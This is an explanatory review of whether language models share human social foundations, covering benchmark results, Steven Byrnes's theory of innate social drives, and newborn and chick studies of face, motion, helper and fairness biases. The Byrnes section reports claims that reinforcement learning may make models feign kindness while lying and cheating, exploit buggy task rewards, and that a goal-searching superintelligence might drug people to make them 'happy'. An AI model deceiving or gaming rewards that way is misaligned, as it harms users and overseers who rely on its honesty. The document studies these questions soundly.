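Nobody seems to have published CoreCognition scores for models released in 2026, but *LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) compared models including GPT 5.3 and Gemini 3 Flash with 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Canada and Germany. The models did well on vocabulary and arithmetic, but all were near chance at recognising rotated shapes. That may be related to the trouble with perspective-taking, since adults seem to rotate a scene mentally to work out how it looks to someone else. On stories about beliefs and emotions, the larger models made mistakes like those of abler children, and the smallest made mistakes like those of less able children. This would be surprising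 if models generally lacked social foundations.

### Training core knowledge in

Luo and colleagues propose to supply core knowledge through generated training data. They would start with a classic experiment and write a *cognitive prototype*, which specifies which details can change and which must stay the same. In Piaget's three-mountains task, for example, a child looks at a model of three mountains and picks the photograph that shows what a doll sees from another side. A physics engine, software that simulates moving objects, could produce many versions with different mountains, dolls and viewpoints, along with the right answers, so nobody would have to label them. Li and colleagues suggest teaching such material before the main pretraining, because children also start with core knowledge.

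The closest thing to a trial is *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (2026), a project that Deng helped lead. The project generated over a million video clips for 150 reasoning tasks and trained an existing video generator, Wan2.2, on up to half a million examples. Wan2.2's score rose from 0.371 to 0.685, compared with 0.974 for people. Its score on kinds of task absent from the training data rose from 0.329 to 0.610, so it had learned more than the specific tasks it trained on. But nearly all the improvement came from the first 200,000 examples.

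This supports the idea that generated data can teach basic skills, up to a point. It doesn't test the claim about order, because the lessons came after pretraining. Also, none of the project's five categories of ability is social. In *Imaginative Perception Tokens Enhance Spatial Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, Bigverdi and colleagues (2026) come closer to a social skill by training a model on simulated rooms to generate the view from another position before it answers a question about that view. But a model could work out what is visible from a position without knowing that a person standing there has seen it.

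### Reaching the same skill by another route

Perhaps models don't need to learn as children do. Blind people learn a great deal about what others can see, and a model might likewise reach a sound understanding of people by starting with complex social behavior rather than the basics.

Li and colleagues reply that core knowledge may reflect principles that any intelligent system needs, since other animals share some of it. In that case, they say, models that develop differently will acquire it too, and a benchmark can track their progress. This supports the benchmark but somewhat weakens the theory, because if ordinary training eventually produces core knowledge, models don't have to start with it.

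Their stronger reply is that models remain unreliable, which suggests that learning from text has not yet given them the knowledge infants have. On this view, models should fail when familiar cues are missing or misleading, as many did with the altered questions. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, from 2026, provides some evidence of this. The two models repeatedly mistook unfamiliar games for ones they knew, such as Tetris, Frogger or Breakout, and wasted moves on the wrong rules. These were not social tasks, but a model could make the same mistake with people, for instance by treating an unusual family quarrel as one of the common kinds.

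If models lack core knowledge, they should also need far more data than infants, because a learner with a poor prior needs more observations to reach the same conclusion. Models do use vastly more text, although Tan and colleagues point out that they get much less of every other kind of experience. But we would expect the same if models started without human priors and eventually acquired them from text. A more telling experiment would teach one model core knowledge first and see whether it then needed less data than an otherwise identical model. *BabyVLM-V2* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the materials for this, with training data modelled on infants' experience and ten tests adapted from a standard set for young children.

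## The case that models lack social drives

Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, has spent years trying to work out the brain mechanism that makes humans care about other people's feelings. He thinks language models lack this mechanism, and that they mostly treat people decently because they copy decent human behavior.

### Two parts of the brain

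Byrnes's account is based on reinforcement learning, in which a reward signal makes a learner more likely to repeat whatever led to the reward. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), he divides the brain into two parts. The *learning subsystem*, which includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, starts out random and learns during life. The *steering subsystem*, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, has a genetically specified design. It supplies innate rewards and penalties, such as the reward for eating when hungry and the penalty of pain.

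Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, which endorses this division, compares the learning subsystem to an artificial neural network whose weights start out random. Pretraining also gives a language model a target, but nothing in that target is specific to people. Byrnes thinks the cortex learns all its concepts from scratch, so he is less of a nativist about knowledge than Spelke, but he is a thorough nativist about motivation.

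Genes can build a circuit that reacts to sugar or a burn, but they can't specify in advance which pattern of activity in the cortex will come to mean "my friend is unhappy", because each brain learns its own patterns. It is therefore puzzling that people react strongly to news about their friends, even when they hear it as gossip.

### From a crude detector to compassion

Byrnes's solution starts with crude detectors. The brainstem can react to something that skitters like a spider, and he thinks it can also react to a face, a human gait or a voice. In his account, any of these human cues turns on a signal he calls the "thinking of a conspecific" flag (a conspecific is a member of the same species). The detectors make mistakes and don't require a concept of a person, so they work like newborns' orienting biases.

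A simple mechanism then learns which thoughts are active when a detector fires, and later switches on the flag when similar thoughts recur. Someone who fears spiders gets nervous when she hears there is one behind her, and the flag can likewise come on when she only thinks about a friend. But if she is daydreaming about Taylor Swift when a spider appears, she shouldn't come to fear Taylor Swift. Byrnes therefore proposes that the detector also draws attention to whatever triggered it, and that the mechanism learns only while attention is on it.

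The flag shows that she has someone in mind, but not how that person feels. To explain how she picks that up, Byrnes proposes that she has learned another link, between the idea of a feeling and the bodily state itself. She learns it from her own experience, because when she is aware of feeling stressed, her body usually is stressed. Suppose she notices that her colleague Zoe looks stressed. The flag briefly turns her attention away from her own body, so any feeling she has in mind is Zoe's. The learned link produces its usual stress signal, but because the flag is on, the steering subsystem can treat the signal as information about Zoe. All this takes a fraction of a second, and she doesn't have to imagine being Zoe.

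Finally, the steering subsystem converts the signal into a reward or a penalty. Roughly:

reward = friendliness × importance × the other's apparent pleasure

Friendliness is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy. Importance is how much seems to be at stake in dealing with the person, and apparent pleasure is negative when the person seems to suffer. In an invented example, Zoe is a friend (+1), matters a lot (3) and seems to be in some pain (−2). The product is −6, a penalty. If Zoe were an enemy (−1), the same pain would bring a reward of 6, so the circuit produces spite as well as compassion.

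Byrnes is sure that the detectors exist and that learning extends their reach, and he is fairly confident about the brief reading of another's feelings. He calls the final circuit speculative and oversimplified, and as far as he knows, nobody has found the cells that would register someone as a friend or an enemy. In an experiment he cites, rats freed trapped companions only when they felt friendly toward them. The result fits the circuit, but he grants that a simpler mechanism could explain it, such as rats finding other rats' happy squeaks rewarding.

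If the sketch is right, a newborn's attraction to faces both directs attention and gives the reward system a fixed reference point for identifying which learned concepts are about people. A model trained on text has neither the reference point nor the reward system.

### Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward

In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes sorts the circuit's rewards by whether the other person is a friend or an enemy, and by whether that person is thinking about you at the time:

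| | Not thinking about you | Thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward | Approval Reward |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward | Provocation Reward |

*Sympathy Reward* is pleasure when a friend or someone you admire seems happy, and displeasure when they seem to suffer. It explains why people want to help and, since a thought can trigger it, why they care about friends who are far away. It also explains some less admirable behaviour, because the displeasure stops if the friend recovers, but also if you look away, persuade yourself that she is fine or start to see her as an enemy, none of which helps her. Byrnes thinks people turn away less often than this would suggest partly because they enjoy being seen as compassionate.

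That enjoyment is an example of *Approval Reward*, which is pleasure when friends and people you admire seem to feel good about you or what you are doing, and displeasure when they seem to feel bad about either. Byrnes thinks it comes from the same circuit. Eye contact strongly triggers the detectors, and someone making eye contact with you is usually thinking about you, so the feelings you pick up at that moment tend to be about you.

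In *Social drives 2* (2025), he uses Approval Reward to explain why people seek credit, avoid blame, want status and follow norms. He also uses it to explain whose norms they follow. For example, 13-year-olds copy 17-year-olds, whom they admire, and ignore 40-year-olds. People can get a weaker form of this reward by imagining how they would look to someone they admire, and he thinks this is much of what we call pride. He guesses that some people do this 10,000 times a day, which would help explain why they follow norms when nobody is watching.

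Two other papers make an innate drive for approval more plausible, though neither is evidence for Byrnes's particular circuit. Sznycer (2019), in *Forms and Functions of the Self-Conscious Emotions*, reviews evidence that pride, shame and guilt evolved to manage how much people value one another. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that approval and disapproval have worked as reward and punishment since early in human history.

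Theriault, Young and Barrett (2021) distinguish the wish for a good reputation from a felt obligation to do what others expect, which people can have without aiming at any reward. Byrnes's account has to accommodate this distinction. He can reply that past rewards leave people wanting to keep a norm for its own sake. That may be right, but it makes the two explanations hard to tell apart by watching what people do.

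A different objection, from a reader of *Social drives 2*, is that approval might keep people punishing norm-breakers once the habit exists, but it can't explain how the habit began, since at first nobody would have admired the punisher. Byrnes answered that people first get angry with those who get in their way, such as a sister who insists on sushi when they want pizza. He said everyone learns from this that anger reveals what a person cares about, so people can then show that they value honesty by getting angry with liars.

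Some people feel a lot of sympathy but care little about approval, or the reverse, which is odd if one circuit produces both. Byrnes suggests that the difference depends on what triggers the circuit. If a person hardly reacts to a voice across the room but reacts strongly to eye contact, her circuit will mostly be triggered when others are thinking about her, and she will learn to want approval. These answers are reasonable, but a theory that can explain so many patterns of behaviour is hard to test by behaviour alone.

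### Copied and rewarded behaviour

In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes writes that pretraining "magically transmutes observations into behavior". When the next letter in a text is "a", training makes the model more likely to produce an "a" in that position. Brains have no equivalent, because predicting what a friend will say means expecting certain sounds, while saying it yourself requires sending commands to your mouth, and there is no straightforward way to convert one into the other. Byrnes's argument here doesn't depend on the details of the circuit.

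Byrnes thinks people imitate each other because they want to, consciously or not, and that this desire ultimately comes from reward. For example, you become more likely to try skateboarding if someone you admire takes it up, and less likely if someone you despise does. A base model needs no such motive, because pretraining makes it continue text as people would.

He argues that without pretraining or social drives, a learner would get facts from watching people but no values. Someone with no social drives who sees Ahmed queuing for ice cream learns what Ahmed wants and how he gets it, but she has no reason to join the queue unless she already likes ice cream. Understanding Ahmed's mind better wouldn't change this, since hunters and soldiers also work out what their targets are thinking without adopting their values.

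A model's kindness could therefore be *copied*, meaning that it comes from predicting what kind people write, or *rewarded*, meaning that something in the system makes other people's welfare or approval rewarding. The two may look the same in a single conversation, but they should differ under further training. In Byrnes's account of the brain, a desire lasts only while it keeps predicting reward, and Sympathy Reward keeps renewing a person's concern for her friends. Nothing renews copied concern this way, so training that rewards something else might weaken it. If training stops, there is no reason for it to fade.

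Byrnes estimates that 99% of the explanation for a current model's skilled behaviour is that humans would do the same in similar circumstances. His illustration, which he says is partly made up, is a hard mathematical proof. A random network has a chance of 10⁻⁵⁰ of producing it. Pretraining raises the chance to 0.1%, training on ratings raises it to 1%, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers raises it to 30%. Counting how many times each stage doubles the probability gives its contribution in bits:

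pretraining: log₂(10⁻³ / 10⁻⁵⁰) ≈ 156 bits

post-training: log₂(0.3 / 10⁻³) ≈ 8 bits

By this count, pretraining accounts for 95% of the total, which is close to his estimate. But we can learn little from the count about whether a model is kind. Raising the chance of a kind answer from 50% to nearly 100% takes only about one bit, so eight bits are more than enough to make a model much kinder or much more ruthless.

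Byrnes expects a change for the worse because of what each training stage selects for. In human writing, kindness is seldom a cover for betrayal, so a pretrained model is far more likely to produce sincere kindness than treacherous kindness. Training on ratings removes rude and incoherent answers but doesn't change the ratio of sincere to treacherous kindness, since raters can't tell them apart. Reinforcement learning on tasks rewards success by any means that the checks allow, and he expects this to favour treachery. As evidence, he cites heavy users' reports that newer reasoning models lie and cheat more than older ones. This evidence is fairly weak, because he also notes that some early training tasks had bugs that rewarded cheating, which developers can fix.

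In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien* (2025), he writes that language models behave to some extent as if they had Approval Reward, because they imitate people who have it. He says he doesn't know ("Beats me") whether this will last as the models grow more powerful.

He is much more confident about the kind of AI he expects to replace them, which would learn by reinforcement and planning with no human behaviour to copy. It would have no Approval Reward unless programmers put one in, and nobody yet knows how. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026; ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) extends the argument to any language model that could go far beyond human knowledge. He thinks going that far would require *consequentialism*, which means searching for whatever actions achieve a given goal. A system that searched well enough might turn "it's good if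 the human is happy" into a plan to drug the human.

### Objections and replies

Some critics think Byrnes overstates the role of innate drives. People in many societies accepted slavery for centuries despite having social instincts, and people came to condemn it partly through argument and cultural change. A language model learns that culture from text and can already apply it to unfamiliar cases, so it might not need the instincts.

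Byrnes replies that people absorb culture because their drives make them want to, and that moral movements succeed by appealing to innate feelings such as compassion or indignation. Nobody campaigns for trees to have an even number of leaves, because no innate feeling supports it. This is a good answer about people but a weaker one about models, since by his own account pretraining makes a model absorb culture whether or not it wants to. The remaining dispute is whether the morality it absorbs will last.

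A commenter on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* thinks a model will probably keep its values as it learns new skills. Developers already use *character training*, post-training that teaches a model to act like a particular sort of person, and they could continue it as the model learns. The model might also interpret new experiences in light of the values it already has, as people do, and so reinforce them. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* says this approach looks promising because a pretrained model already has human concepts such as "helpful", which developers can select for without much difficulty, but doubts that it will work for superintelligence.

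Byrnes answers with a thought experiment in which developers seal millions of language models in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years, hoping to find new sciences when they open it. The models would have to keep updating their weights, and there would have to be some way to choose which new ideas to keep. He thinks only success at some objective could provide a reliable test, and that over the centuries the niceness from pretraining would get "diluted away".

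Dilution is a danger if the new training contains nothing about character. If a model trains on ten times as much new material as it started with, the original makes up an eleventh of the total, and that fraction keeps shrinking as training continues. But if developers devote a tenth of all new training to character, character's share of the total never falls below a tenth. Whether a tenth is enough has to be tested, because a small amount of training can have a large effect, but a strong incentive to cheat might overwhelm it.

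In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on His Mainline Takeoff* (2026), the podcaster Liron Shapira, who shares much of Byrnes's pessimism, raised evidence from current models with him. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had done work that would have taken Shapira a weekend and then waited for his next instruction, although he had expected an AI able to carry out long tasks to be hard to stop or redirect. Another commenter on Byrnes's essay noted that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of training, so studies that credit pretraining with most of a model's abilities may be out of date. Together these points count somewhat against Byrnes's view, because if reinforcement learning erodes copied decency, heavily trained agents ought to be showing it.

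Byrnes replied that the AI he fears will work differently, and he conceded that he would probably have underestimated what language models could do. If that difference means that good behaviour by language models is no evidence against his main forecast, then their bad behaviour does not support it much either. The reply does not apply to his claim that reinforcement learning makes language models less trustworthy, which researchers can test now.

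### What would count for and against him

A clean test would give copies of one base model different amounts of reinforcement learning on tasks such as programming, without any character training. If Byrnes is right, the copies with more training should show less concern for others but recognise people's feelings about as well as the copies with less. Evidence against his view would be concern that held steady as training increased, especially on tasks where the copies could score higher by treating someone badly.

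Released models give a less clear comparison, because developers usually combine training on tasks with training for good behaviour. If a released model is considerate, the kindness it copied from human text may have lasted, or the developer's training may have kept reinforcing it. A decline in considerate behaviour is also ambiguous if the tasks accidentally rewarded cheating, since people cheat under bad incentives despite their social drives.

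Evidence from inside a model could also challenge Byrnes. Researchers might find an internal signal that rises when someone else is suffering, and find that altering it changes how hard the model tries to help. Byrnes could reply that the model had copied this too. But if the signal kept working after training that rewarded the model for ignoring suffering, it would be doing much of what he thinks only an innate reward can do. An agent trained only by reinforcement, without human examples or social reward, would be an even stronger counterexample if it helped people when doing so left it worse off.

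Byrnes's theory of the brain needs separate evidence. He suggests finding the circuit that detects faces and tracing where its signals go. Finding cells that respond both to a face and to the thought of an absent friend, and that influence reward, would support the theory. The theory would be wrong if concern for others depended mainly on how children grow up, with no innate detector behind it. Even then, a language model's kindness could still be only a copy of human kindness.

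## How much human social perception is innate

All three positions depend on human babies being born with some social priors. Byrnes's position requires inborn detectors for faces and movement, Spelke's requires inborn systems for agents and social beings, and text can pass on innate priors only if its writers had some. The evidence varies greatly between priors, from good for a bias toward face-like patterns to poor for an innate expectation that people will share fairly.

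### Faces

In 1975, Carolyn Goren and colleagues moved drawings of faces slowly past babies who were typically nine minutes old. The babies turned further to follow a normal face than one with jumbled features. Most later studies tested older babies, who might already have learned to prefer faces.

Rosa Salva and colleagues avoided this problem by giving babies and chicks the same test. They showed 13 newborns, one to five days old, a photograph of a woman's face next to a scrambled version with the same colours and the same mix of coarse and fine detail. The babies spent 78% of their looking time on the face, and the older babies showed no stronger preference than the younger ones. The 40 chicks had hatched in the dark and lived alone in lit cages. The experimenters covered the chicks' eyes whenever they handled them, so no chick had seen a face of any kind. On their second day of life,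 29 of the 40 walked to the face first, and on average the chicks spent 71% of their choosing time beside it.

Because the face was human, the chicks can't have been recognising a hen. The best-known explanation is a built-in detector that the psychologists John Morton and Mark Johnson named Conspec. In their account, it responds to little more than three dark blobs in a triangle on an oval background, and finer distinctions are learned from experience. That would explain why newborns in several studies did not look longer at human faces than at monkey faces, but preferred human ones three months later.

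In *Face perception and processing in early infancy*, Simion and Di Giorgio (2015) offer a rival account in which newborns may have no face detector. They propose that newborns prefer top-heavy patterns, which have more elements in the upper half, and patterns whose contents fit their outline, such as two blobs at the wide end of a shape and one at the narrow end. Faces have both properties. In their laboratory's experiments, newborns preferred three blobs scattered across the top of an outline to a face-like arrangement. They also preferred a scrambled face with most of its features at the top to a real face, but by three months, infants preferred the real face.

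These results are awkward for Conspec, but a preference for top-heavy patterns does not easily explain some other findings. Newborns lose their preference for a face-like pattern when the experimenter reverses light and dark, although the pattern is as top-heavy as before. Simion and Di Giorgio reply that the reversal may make the pattern hard for newborns to pick out from its background. Kobylkov and Vallortigara, who favour an innate detector, note in *Face detection mechanisms* (2024) that chicks show no general preference for top-heavy patterns, and that scalp recordings of electrical activity in babies one to four days old show no such bias either. They also recorded from individual neurons in chicks that had never seen a face. Some of these neurons responded strongly to three blobs arranged like a face and much less to the same blobs upside down or arranged lopsidedly.

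This is strong evidence for a face detector in chicks, but the question remains open for babies. On both accounts, newborns have an unlearned bias that makes them look at faces. The accounts differ over whether evolution produced the bias for that purpose or whether it is a side effect of how an immature visual system works.

Arcaro and colleagues (2017) raised three macaques without letting them see a face; their keepers wore welding masks. Brain scans later showed that these monkeys had not developed the patches of cortex that respond to faces in other macaques. They also took no special interest in faces and looked at hands instead. Arcaro and colleagues concluded that seeing faces is necessary for face patches to develop.

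Kobylkov and Vallortigara accept that the face patches need experience to develop, but they don't accept that the bias toward faces does. An inborn detector below the cortex might direct a young animal's attention to faces while the cortex learns about them. This idea fits the finding that the monkeys raised normally were attracted to faces before their patches appeared. A long period without faces might also have disrupted the deprived monkeys' development. However, Rosa Salva and colleagues cite an earlier study in which Japanese macaques with no experience of faces preferred them to objects, so deprivation does not always remove the preference. The two monkey results are hard to reconcile, and the case for an innate bias depends more on chicks and human newborns.

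### Direct gaze

Farroni and colleagues (2002) showed two- to five-day-old babies pairs of photographs of a face, one looking straight ahead and one looking to the side. The babies looked longer at the face with direct gaze. This is the main evidence that people are born sensitive to eye contact, which would be a more social prior than a preference for three blobs arranged like a face.

This finding has few replications. Rosa Salva and colleagues list one other study with the same result, which used simplified drawings of faces, but Farroni led that one too. In another follow-up in 2006, her group found the preference only when the face was upright and turned straight toward the baby. A separate group found a related result, that newborns look longer at faces with open eyes than at faces with closed eyes, but this doesn't test gaze direction.

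Simion and Di Giorgio warn that none of these studies matched the pictures for simple visual properties such as the amount of fine detail. When researchers put human eyes, with their visible whites, into a monkey's face, newborns did not prefer it to the same face with its own eyes. If newborns were attracted to human eyes in themselves, they should have preferred the face with human eyes.

Even if newborns' preference for direct gaze is innate, it may not be a separate prior. Rosa Salva and colleagues suggest that they prefer it because a face looking straight ahead better matches the pattern Conspec detects. In that case, a baby who seems to seek eye contact is only looking at the best available example of a face, and learns later that eyes pointing at her mean someone is paying attention to her.

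### The movement of living things

A walking animal is still recognizable in a film that shows only a dot of light on each main joint against a black background. *Visually Inexperienced Chicks Exhibit Spontaneous Preference for Biological Motion Patterns* (Vallortigara, Regolin and Marconato, 2005) used such films to separate how a hen moves from how she looks. The researchers tested 765 chicks that had hatched in total darkness. Each chick first spent half an hour on a treadmill, still in the dark, because earlier work had shown that these preferences appear only after some physical activity. It then spent six minutes in a runway with a different film at each end.

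The chicks spent more time near 13 dots that moved like a walking hen than near 13 that moved at random, or near a hen-shaped set of dots that turned as one solid object. But they did not prefer the hen to a walking cat, a potential predator, or to a scrambled hen, in which each dot kept its own movement but started from the wrong place. Vallortigara and colleagues concluded that chicks respond to *semi-rigid* motion, in which some points stay a fixed distance apart, like a knee and an ankle, while others move closer together and further apart. All walking vertebrates move this way. Such a broad bias works because the first large animal a chick meets is usually its mother, and the chick then quickly learns what she looks like.

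When Vallortigara and colleagues published this, the evidence from people was inconclusive because infants had shown the preference only from about four months of age. *Life is in motion (through a chick's eye)* (Lemaire and Vallortigara, 2022) describes a later study that found it in two-day-old babies. Newborns can also tell an object that starts moving by itself from one that something else sets in motion. Chicks prefer an object that changes speed to one that moves steadily, and researchers have now replicated this result twice. Speeding up without a push suggests an internal source of energy, which most animals have and most objects lack.

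Whether chicks have any inborn sense of what happens between animals is much less certain. *Innate sensitivity to face-to-face biological motion* (Zanon, Lemaire and colleagues, 2024) gave 240 chicks a choice between two pairs of hens drawn as moving dots, one pair walking toward each other and the other walking back to back. Only 52% of the chicks went to the facing pair first, which is no better than chance. Over half an hour, females spent slightly more time near the facing pair, and males showed no preference. The effect in females was small (a standardised difference of 0.2; by convention, 0.5 is medium), and the researchers calculated that the test had only a 60% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

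Zanon and colleagues interpret the result as an expectation about the social world, and they point out that hens are more sociable than cocks. They also mention a simpler possibility that would not require chicks to have any idea of an interaction. Chicks tend to line themselves up with the direction in which a dot-animal is walking, and lining up with either member of a facing pair would keep a chick close to both.

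Giorgio Vallortigara is an author of every chick study described so far in this section and of the two reviews that defend their interpretation. Other laboratories had earlier found that chicks approach the head of a stuffed hen, so the general conclusion about faces is better supported. The more specific claims about movement would benefit from more tests by researchers with no stake in them.

### Helpers and hinderers

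A preference for those who help others would be a much richer prior, because it requires some understanding of others' goals. In 2007, Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants a wooden shape with eyes, the climber, that tried and failed to get up a hill. One character, the helper, pushed it up, and another, the hinderer, pushed it down. When the infants were allowed to reach for either character, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds chose the helper. Infants also chose the helper over a neutral character, and a neutral character over the hinderer.

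Damian Scarf and colleagues (2012), in *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?*, noticed that the climber bounced up and down when it reached the top. Infants might like the bouncing and therefore like whichever character appeared with it. When the climber bounced at the bottom of the hill instead, infants tended to choose the hinderer. Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, replied that the result depends on whether the climber looks toward the top. If its eyes don't point uphill, infants may not realise that it wants to get there. When its eyes did point uphill, infants preferred the helper whether or not the climber bounced.

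Other laboratories had trouble replicating the original result. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, used animated videos and took detailed advice from Hamlin, and 16 of their 32 infants reached for the helper. The largest test is ManyBabies 4, a preregistered study by 37 laboratories on five continents, published as *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025). The laboratories tested 1,018 infants between five and a half and ten and a half months old, and 567 met the conditions for the analysis. Among those who saw a climber, 49.34% chose the helper. Among those who saw the same pushes applied to a lifeless object, 55.85% chose the character that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from 50%, and the two figures did not differ reliably from each other.

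The two percentages and the total imply that about 379 infants saw the social version. The uncertainty around 49.34% is then

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 379) ≈ 0.05

or about five percentage points either way. The hill scene as the laboratories staged it could therefore have produced a true preference of 54% at the very most, compared with 93% in the original study. The project lost nearly half its infants to exclusions, which is a weakness, but it's hard to see how that alone could hide an effect as large as the original one.

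*Infants' Social Evaluations Revisited* pooled 181 results from 4,036 infants up to 32 months old, who watched scenes of helping, comforting and fair sharing. Overall, 64% of infants preferred the kinder character, give or take three or four points. The preference hardly changed with age, which is weak evidence that it is innate, since a learned preference would probably grow. But larger studies found smaller effects, which often happens when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished, although the researchers' checks found no sign of that here. Results also differed depending on whether infants watched a live show or a film.

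The preference may exist but be hard to detect with the hill scene, which could explain the gap between 64% and 49%. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* reports the preference using a different scene, in which a character tries to get a ball, and measuring looking time instead of reaching. Reaching gives only one binary result per infant, so it may be a noisier measure. However, the pooled data offer limited support for this explanation, because the preference was similar across types of scene and measure.

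The strongest evidence that the preference for helping could be innate comes from five-day-old babies. *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions* (Geraci, Surian, Hamlin and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which researchers showed newborns two looping films side by side. In one, a grey ball tried to get up a slope and another ball pushed it to the top. In the other, the second ball pushed it to the bottom. Fourteen of 18 newborns looked longer at the helping, for an average of 45.6 seconds compared with 30.1. When the grey ball never moved by itself, so there was nobody to help, only six of 18 looked longer at the upward push. The researchers repeated the social version with 18 new babies, and 14 again looked longer at the helping. In a simpler version, 14 of 18 looked longer at a ball that approached another than at one that moved away.

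A split of 14 to 4 or more would happen by luck about 3% of the time in a single experiment, so getting it repeatedly is impressive. But the samples are small, and the first author moved universities before she could repeat the non-social control. In the first helping experiment, the preference appeared only in the first of two one-minute trials. The control also removes the climbing ball's own attempts to move, so newborns may just like to see a ball continue in the direction it was already trying to go. And if five-day-olds can tell helping from hindering, it is puzzling that hundreds of infants several months older reached for the two characters equally often.

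Geraci and colleagues say it is still unclear whether infants' earliest responses are moral. Looking longer at helping would be an orienting bias, which a baby can have without approving of the helper or wanting to help.

Studies of other animals give little reason to think that a preference for helpers is evolutionarily old, as the bias toward faces is. Hirel, Meunier and colleagues (2025), in *Tonkean macaques do not prefer the helper or the hinderer*, showed the hill scene to 12 monkeys of a tolerant, sociable species. The monkeys chose the helper 26 times and the hinderer 22 times, though they watched the films only about 40% of the time. Dogs in an earlier study had no preference, and bonobos preferred the hinderer, both on film and when human actors played the parts. The bonobo researchers suspect that hindering looked dominant and that bonobos benefit from having dominant friends.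 But Hirel and colleagues note that chimpanzees and orangutans have preferred a generous person to a selfish one, and that capuchin monkeys have avoided people who refused to help.

### Fair shares

Looking-time studies have found that infants as young as about four months expect equal sharing, as did the nine-month-olds who watched a woman hand out items to puppets. Stephanie Sloane, Renée Baillargeon and David Premack (2012) found the same expectation at 19 months. They also found that 21-month-olds looked longer when two people received the same reward although only one had worked, so children of that age seem to expect rewards to reflect work.

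There is direct evidence that experience affects this expectation. Talee Ziv and Jessica Sommerville (2017) tested 150 infants between six and 15 months old. Infants began to look longer at a three-to-one split than at an even one between six and 12 months. Around that age, infants who had started sharing at home were more likely to show the expectation, and among older infants, those with siblings showed it more strongly. Infants with siblings have more opportunities to see things divided and more reason to care how they are divided. These correlations do not prove that sharing teaches fairness. The age at which the expectation appeared also conflicts with the positive results at four months, perhaps because the scenes were different.

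Expecting others to share equally is different from disliking unequal shares oneself, which researchers call *inequity aversion*. *Disadvantageous* inequity aversion is objecting to getting less than someone else, and *advantageous* inequity aversion is objecting to getting more. Peter Blake and colleagues (2015) let children in seven societies accept or reject divisions of sweets between themselves and another child. Children in all seven came to reject getting less as they grew older, but older children also rejected getting more only in the United States, Canada and Uganda. Objecting to one's own advantage, which is closer to what most people mean by fairness, seems to depend a good deal on where a child grows up.

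In 2024, Oded Ritov and colleagues pooled the data from 23 studies of inequity aversion, covering 18 species, and found no evidence of it in animals other than humans. Their result weakens what was long the best argument that inequity aversion has deep biological roots, a 2003 experiment by Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal. In that experiment, capuchin monkeys that had willingly worked for cucumber often refused it after seeing another monkey get a grape. But they may have refused it simply because they could see a grape and wanted that instead.

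This removes an argument for innate fairness, but it doesn't show that people learn fairness. Humans may have evolved a sense of fairness after they split from other apes, because they depend so much on cooperation with people outside the family. No other species talks either, yet few people conclude that biology contributes nothing to language. But without supporting evidence from other animals or newborns, the case for an innate expectation of fairness depends almost entirely on studies of infants who have already lived among people for months.

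### Heyes's case for cultural learning

Cecilia Heyes, a psychologist at Oxford, thinks researchers have credited genes with far too much. In *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018), she argues that imitation, language and the ability to understand other minds are more like literacy than like eyesight. Writing is only a few thousand years old, too recent for evolution to have built a brain system for reading it, yet literate adults have a specialised one. Heyes thinks children similarly build their systems for understanding other minds through conversation and instruction from people who already have them. The study of Nicaraguan signers is the kind of evidence she relies on.

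She thinks babies inherit what she calls a starter kit, which includes a tolerant and sociable temperament, a tendency to attend to faces and voices, and unusually powerful general abilities to learn and to control their behaviour. The chick and newborn studies of faces and movement are consistent with her view, because they describe the kind of simple bias she expects genes to supply.

Research on newborn imitation gives her some support. From 1977 onwards, many psychologists believed that babies copy facial gestures such as sticking out the tongue within days of birth. Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues (2016) tested 106 infants four times in their first nine weeks, using a wider range of gestures than earlier studies. The babies were no more likely to stick out their tongues after seeing someone do it than after seeing other things. The behavior that textbooks had described as imitation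 for decades may have been only a general response to anything interesting.

Heyes's critics accuse her of holding the two sides to different standards. Marco Del Giudice (2019) objects to how she uses twin studies and cultural differences. One large twin study found that genes explained little of the variation in five-year-olds' understanding of other minds, which Heyes takes as a sign that children learn it. But heritability measures how much genes contribute to differences between people, so a trait that everyone inherits can have a heritability near zero. For example, genes explain almost none of the variation in how many legs people have, because most people who lack a leg lost it in an accident.

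Another reply is that even a well-taught child must connect what she is taught with something. A child who learns the word "want" from her mother will learn it more easily if she already expects people to reach for what they want. Heyes can answer that general learning could supply that expectation in the first few months. A reliable preference for helpers at five days old would be much harder for her to explain, because a newborn has seen almost nobody help anybody. The result from Geraci and colleagues therefore matters a great deal, and a large replication in several hospitals, with the control included, would be more useful than another study of one-year-olds.

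### A ranking

The evidence that each prior is innate, from best to worst, looks roughly like this:

1. **A bias toward face-like patterns.** It appears in newborns and in chicks that have never seen a face. The main dispute is over which features trigger it.
2. **A bias toward the way animals move.** The controls are good and the chick samples are large, but fewer independent groups have tested it.
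3. **A preference for direct gaze.** Newborns seem to have it, but it may be a by-product of the bias toward faces.
4. **A preference for helpers.** One small set of newborn experiments supports it, and the largest study of older infants found nothing.
5. **An expectation of fair shares.** Infants do seem to acquire it, but nobody has found it in newborns, and it seems to vary with experience.

The priors at the top are quite crude orienting biases. They would be enough for Byrnes's theory. They give less support to Spelke's claim that infants start with a system for understanding social beings, because a chick that treats a cat like a hen shows little such understanding.

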